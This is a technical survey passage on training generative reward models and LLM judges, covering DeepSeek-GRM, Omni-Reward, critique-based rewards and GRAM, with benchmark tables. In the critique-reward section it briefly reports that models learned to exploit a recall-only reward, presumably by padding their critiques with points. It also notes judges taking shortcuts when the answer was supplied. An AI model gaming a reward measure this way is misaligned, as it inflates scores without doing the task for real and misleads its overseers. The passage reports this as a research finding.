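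In a preliminary test, a judge's accuracy depended on which principles it used. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with its own, and 68.0% with principles that GPT-4o wrote and the researchers filtered. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles. The filter kept only principles that had led to the right answer, so the test shows that useful criteria exist but not that a judge can reliably find them.

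In the first training stage, Liu and colleagues sampled judgements and kept the correct ones, leaving out questions that the model always got right. For some samples, they included the best answer in the prompt. They noticed that the model then sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks. Mahan and colleagues had suspected a similar problem in their judge, which was trained on explanations of a known answer.

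The second stage is reinforcement learning. A judgement receives a reward of +1 if it scores the best answer strictly higher than all the others, and −1 otherwise. As with RM-R1, the principles receive no separate reward.

All the evaluators below use Gemma-2-27B, a larger base than in most same-base comparisons:

| Evaluator | RewardBench (%) | RMB (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 83.4 | 64.8 |
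| Bradley–Terry scalar model | 81.7 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, first stage only | 84.5 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 86.0 | 69.0 |

DeepSeek-GRM scores three to four points higher than the prompted judge, and about half of that gain comes from reinforcement learning. Its lead over the scalar model is larger, especially on RMB. But the scalar model beat the prompted judge by four points on the human-preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations and by eight on the correctness part. Averaged over all four tests, the two were nearly level, with 68.6% for the scalar model and 67.8% for the judge.

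#### What extra samples add

A judge that reasons can give a different verdict each time, and DeepSeek-GRM uses this variation. It judges the same answers repeatedly in shuffled order and adds up the scores. Suppose three judgements score answers A and B 7–7, 8–6 and 7–8. The first is a tie and the other two disagree, but the totals favour A by 22 to 21. With eight judgements, totals can range from 8 to 80, so ties become much rarer.

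Sampling more judgements doesn't correct the bad ones, so Liu and colleagues also trained a scalar model to predict whether each written judgement is correct and used it to guide the vote. They found that repeated sampling from the 27B model could improve results more than using larger models, with up to 671 billion parameters. Repeated sampling doesn't help a scalar reward model because it gives the same response the same score every time.

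Each additional sample requires more compute. Liu and colleagues used up to 32 judgements per question, as many as STaR-DPO. RM-R1 also became more accurate as its reasoning limit increased from 512 to 8,192 tokens, but Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each limit, so longer reasoning during training may account for some of the gain.

### Putting the criterion in the input

RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM have to infer which criteria matter. *Omni-Reward* instead gives a scalar model the criterion as text, along with the prompt and the output, so the same output can receive different scores for different purposes.

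One test item asks what a superposition state is in quantum physics. The first answer describes a linear combination of eigenstates, and the second compares superposition to a spinning coin that is both heads and tails. The annotators preferred the first answer for a research-level explanation and the second for readers without a technical background. With rewards invented for illustration, a scalar model could represent this as follows:

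| Criterion | Reward for the formal answer | Reward for the coin | Probability that the formal answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-level, with formal definitions | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| Intuitive for a general reader | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.21 |

The losses for these two judgements are 0.17 and 0.24. A model that isn't given the criterion must give each answer the same score both times, so it can't get both judgements right. If both criteria are equally common in training, its lowest possible average loss is 0.69, which it reaches by giving both answers the same score.

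#### Accuracy on new criteria

The model is built on the 8-billion-parameter MiniCPM-o-2.6. The researchers trained it on 248,000 ordinary preference pairs and 69,000 pairs that each came with a criterion. GPT-4o wrote each training criterion to favour one of the outputs, and three other models checked the result. For the test, doctoral students wrote new criteria by hand and labelled the preferred output, so the test measures accuracy on criteria from outside the training set. But some test prompts and images come from the same collections as the training data.

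The figures below leave out ties because the researchers chose the scalar model's tie threshold to maximise its test accuracy. All are percentages.

| Output to judge | Task in training | Prompted base model | Ordinary pairs only | With criterion pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | Yes | 74.0 | 62.3 | 85.8 | 88.3 |
| Answers about images | Yes | 66.1 | 61.4 | 72.8 | 76.3 |
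| Images | Yes | 58.5 | 68.0 | 67.1 | 70.8 |
| Videos | Yes | 61.2 | 68.9 | 72.8 | 72.5 |
| Answers about videos | No | 71.6 | 74.2 | 79.5 | 78.7 |
| Answers about audio | No | 69.8 | 59.3 | 75.5 | – |
| Audio clips | No | 54.8 | 66.2 | 66.4 | – |
| 3D objects | No | 54.9 | 73.9 | 77.7 | 77.7 |
| Edited images | No | 48.8 | 58.9 | 65.7 | 72.5 |

Training on ordinary preference pairs lowered accuracy on text answers from 74.0% to 62.3%, even though the training data included 50,000 text pairs. The base model could already apply a criterion to text reasonably well, and this training apparently taught it to judge overall quality instead. Adding criterion pairs raised accuracy above 74.0%. These results are some of the clearest evidence for objective mismatch, although the prompted base model also had the advantage of comparing the outputs side by side.

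On the five kinds of task missing from training, accuracy averages 72.9% with criterion pairs and 66.5% without them. The gain is 16 points for answers about audio but almost zero for audio clips. For images, which were in the training data, the criterion pairs didn't help.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, still does slightly better without any training for the task, averaging 76.7% on the seven tasks it could judge, against 74.5% for the trained model. Two older kinds of reward model beat both on their own specialities, with HPSv2 scoring 73.7% on images and UnifiedReward 79.8% on videos. Many of the criteria probably agree with overall quality, and HPSv2 also benefits because some of the test images come from its own dataset.

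Naming a criterion doesn't guarantee that a prompted judge will apply it. Claude's accuracy was 18.5 points lower when the criterion conflicted with its usual preference than when the two agreed, and GPT-4o mini's was 26.3 points lower. Part of this gap is inevitable, because when the two agree, a judge can answer correctly from its usual preference without reading the criterion.

Reasoning did little to improve strong judges that had already been given the criterion. It raised Claude's accuracy from 75.7% to 76.7%, left GPT-4o mini's unchanged at 74.4% and lowered that of a 32B Qwen model from 76.4% to 73.9%. Smaller models gained three to six percentage points.

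### Learning from written critiques

A stated criterion specifies what the evaluator should judge, and an annotator's written critique adds the reasons for a particular choice. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (January 2026), Wang and colleagues use the written critiques in HelpSteer3 to reward a generative model for finding the same reasons as the annotator.

GPT-5 mini extracts the main points from the human critique and the model's critique, then measures their overlap with the F1 score, which combines two proportions: how many of the model's points match the annotator's, and how many of the annotator's points the model found. If the annotator makes two points and the model makes three, two of which match, F1 is 0.8. If only one matches, it is 0.4. The total reward is:

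- −1 for an invalid format
- 0 for a wrong verdict
- 1 for a correct verdict with an F1 of 0.5 or less
- 1 + λ for a correct verdict with an F1 above 0.5, where λ is at most 1

The model gets no extra reward for a good critique if its verdict is wrong. When Wang and colleagues removed this rule, accuracy fell. They also avoided basing the reward only on the share of human points that the model found, because models learned to exploit that measure, presumably by listing as many points as possible.

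Most preference datasets have no critiques. Rewarding critiques only where they existed did worse than rewarding verdicts alone, so Wang and colleagues trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the critique reward for pairs without critiques. They updated it throughout training because its accuracy otherwise declined as the evaluator's writing changed.

#### What the critiques add

With the same 164,000 training pairs, the 7B model scored as follows:

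| Benchmark | Verdicts only (%) | With critiques (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 (in-distribution) | 71.3 | 73.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 54.4 | 57.6 |
| SCAN-HPD | 67.1 | 68.2 |
| HREF | 66.5 | 69.3 |
| LitBench | 65.4 | 65.8 |
| WQ_Arena | 53.1 | 54.2 |
| WPB | 53.3 | 55.2 |

The average gain is 1.9 points, or 1.7 without HelpSteer3. Wang and colleagues report an average of 64.8% for their model, but its seven scores average 63.4%. The gain on LitBench's Reddit stories is less than half a point, so reasons from general chat data seem to transfer poorly to literary taste.

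The critiques made a bigger difference in best-of-N selection. Without selection, a generator solved 77.1% of the programming problems in HumanEval+. The rate fell to 75.0% when the verdict-only evaluator chose among eight answers, but rose to 86.0% with the critique-trained evaluator. The gain on mathematics was smaller, 67.6% against 66.0%. An evaluator that has learned to find real faults may be less likely to choose a bad answer, even if its pairwise accuracy is only slightly higher.

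Critique rewards lengthen each training step by 26% for the 7B model and 17% for the 32B model, even when the scoring runs in parallel. They also require human critiques and many calls to GPT-5 mini. Scalar models still do better at the smaller size, where Skywork's 8B Llama-based model from 2024 averages 68.7% on these benchmarks. The 32B critique-trained model averages 73.0%, compared with 71.8% for a 70B scalar model and 74.6% for GPT-5.

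### Training on outputs before preferences

All these methods need preference labels for most of their training. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, add a first stage that needs no labels. They train a language model to write two different answers to each prompt, one after the other. They intend this to teach the model what answers look like and how they vary. In the second stage, the model learns from labelled pairs to output "A" or "B" to indicate the better answer, without written reasoning.

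The second stage also uses label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. If d is the score for the correct verdict minus the score for the wrong one, the loss is:

loss = −ln σ(d) + ε · d

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second penalises large differences. GRAM uses ε = 0.1, so the loss is lowest when the difference d is about 2.2 and the model gives the labelled answer a probability of 0.9. Training therefore doesn't push easy pairs further apart than this.

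The following models all start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and learn from the same 400,000 labelled pairs. The two right-hand columns are out-of-distribution tests.

| Evaluator | In-distribution (%) | RewardBench (%) | HHH-Alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Scalar, also trained to generate text | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| Generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Generative with label smoothing | 67.9 | 80.7 | 79.5 |
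| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |

The plain scalar model scores 2.5 points higher than the plain generative model on the in-distribution test, a small difference with 1,000 pairs, but about six points lower on RewardBench. Neither model generates reasoning, so reasoning can't explain the reversal. As in the experiment by Mahan and colleagues, the generative model receives both answers together and keeps the original output layer. Also training the scalar model to generate text closes more than half of the RewardBench gap, which suggests that preserving the base model's language ability partly explains the gap.

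Label smoothing alone adds less than a point on RewardBench, so the first stage probably provides most of GRAM's further five-point gain. That stage used the same answer pairs as the second stage, but without the labels, so the benefit came from learning to write the answers rather than from seeing a wider range of them.

#### Unlabelled outputs from the target task

A summarisation experiment tests whether the first stage can improve coverage without labels. Each model learned from the same number of labelled summary pairs, 5,000:

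| First stage | Accuracy on summaries (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| General answers, without summaries | 67.4 |
| General answers, including summaries | 71.6 |
| Summaries only | 74.7 |

Unlabelled summaries raised the score by about seven points more than unrelated answers did. This is useful to developers with a new generation task because generating outputs costs much less than having people compare them. In a separate experiment, GRAM reached 75.6% with 3,000 labelled summary pairs, close to the 77.8% of a model trained on 92,000.

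Feng and colleagues found that GRAM sometimes beat a scalar model on helpfulness and harmlessness but consistently did worse on instruction following and mathematics. Better labels can also matter more than GRAM's extra stage. On RewardBench, Chen and colleagues list the scalar models ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B at 90.4% and 92.5%, above GRAM's 85.1%. GRAM also needs another output to compare against and normally judges the pair in both orders, which adds computation.

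### Gains by method

Gains are in percentage points. The benchmarks differ, so the sizes of the gains don't rank the methods.

| Method | What it changes | Out-of-distribution gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 32B | Writes a rubric or solution before the verdict | 3.8 on average over three benchmarks | Same base and pairs, trained on verdicts only |
| RM-R1, 7B on Qwen2.5 | The same | 4.4 on average over four benchmarks | Prompted base model |
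| S2J, 7B | Also rewards the judge's own solution | 5.8 on average over four benchmarks | Prompted base model |
| BTPO, 3B | Trains reasoning with the Bradley–Terry loss | Not tested; 1.3 to 4.4 in distribution | Scalar model with the same base and pairs |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | Writes principles and a critique before scoring | 2.6 on RewardBench, 4.2 on RMB | Prompted judge with the same base |
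| Omni-Reward | Adds a stated criterion to the input | 6.4 on average over five new kinds of task | Same base, trained on ordinary pairs only |
| Critique training, 7B | Rewards agreement with annotators' reasons | 1.7 on average over six benchmarks | Same base and pairs, trained on verdicts only |
| GRAM, 8B | Learns to write answers first and uses label smoothing | 5.1 on RewardBench | Generative model with the same base and labels |
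| GRAM, 8B | The same, plus a generative verdict | 11.0 on RewardBench | Scalar model with the same base and labels |
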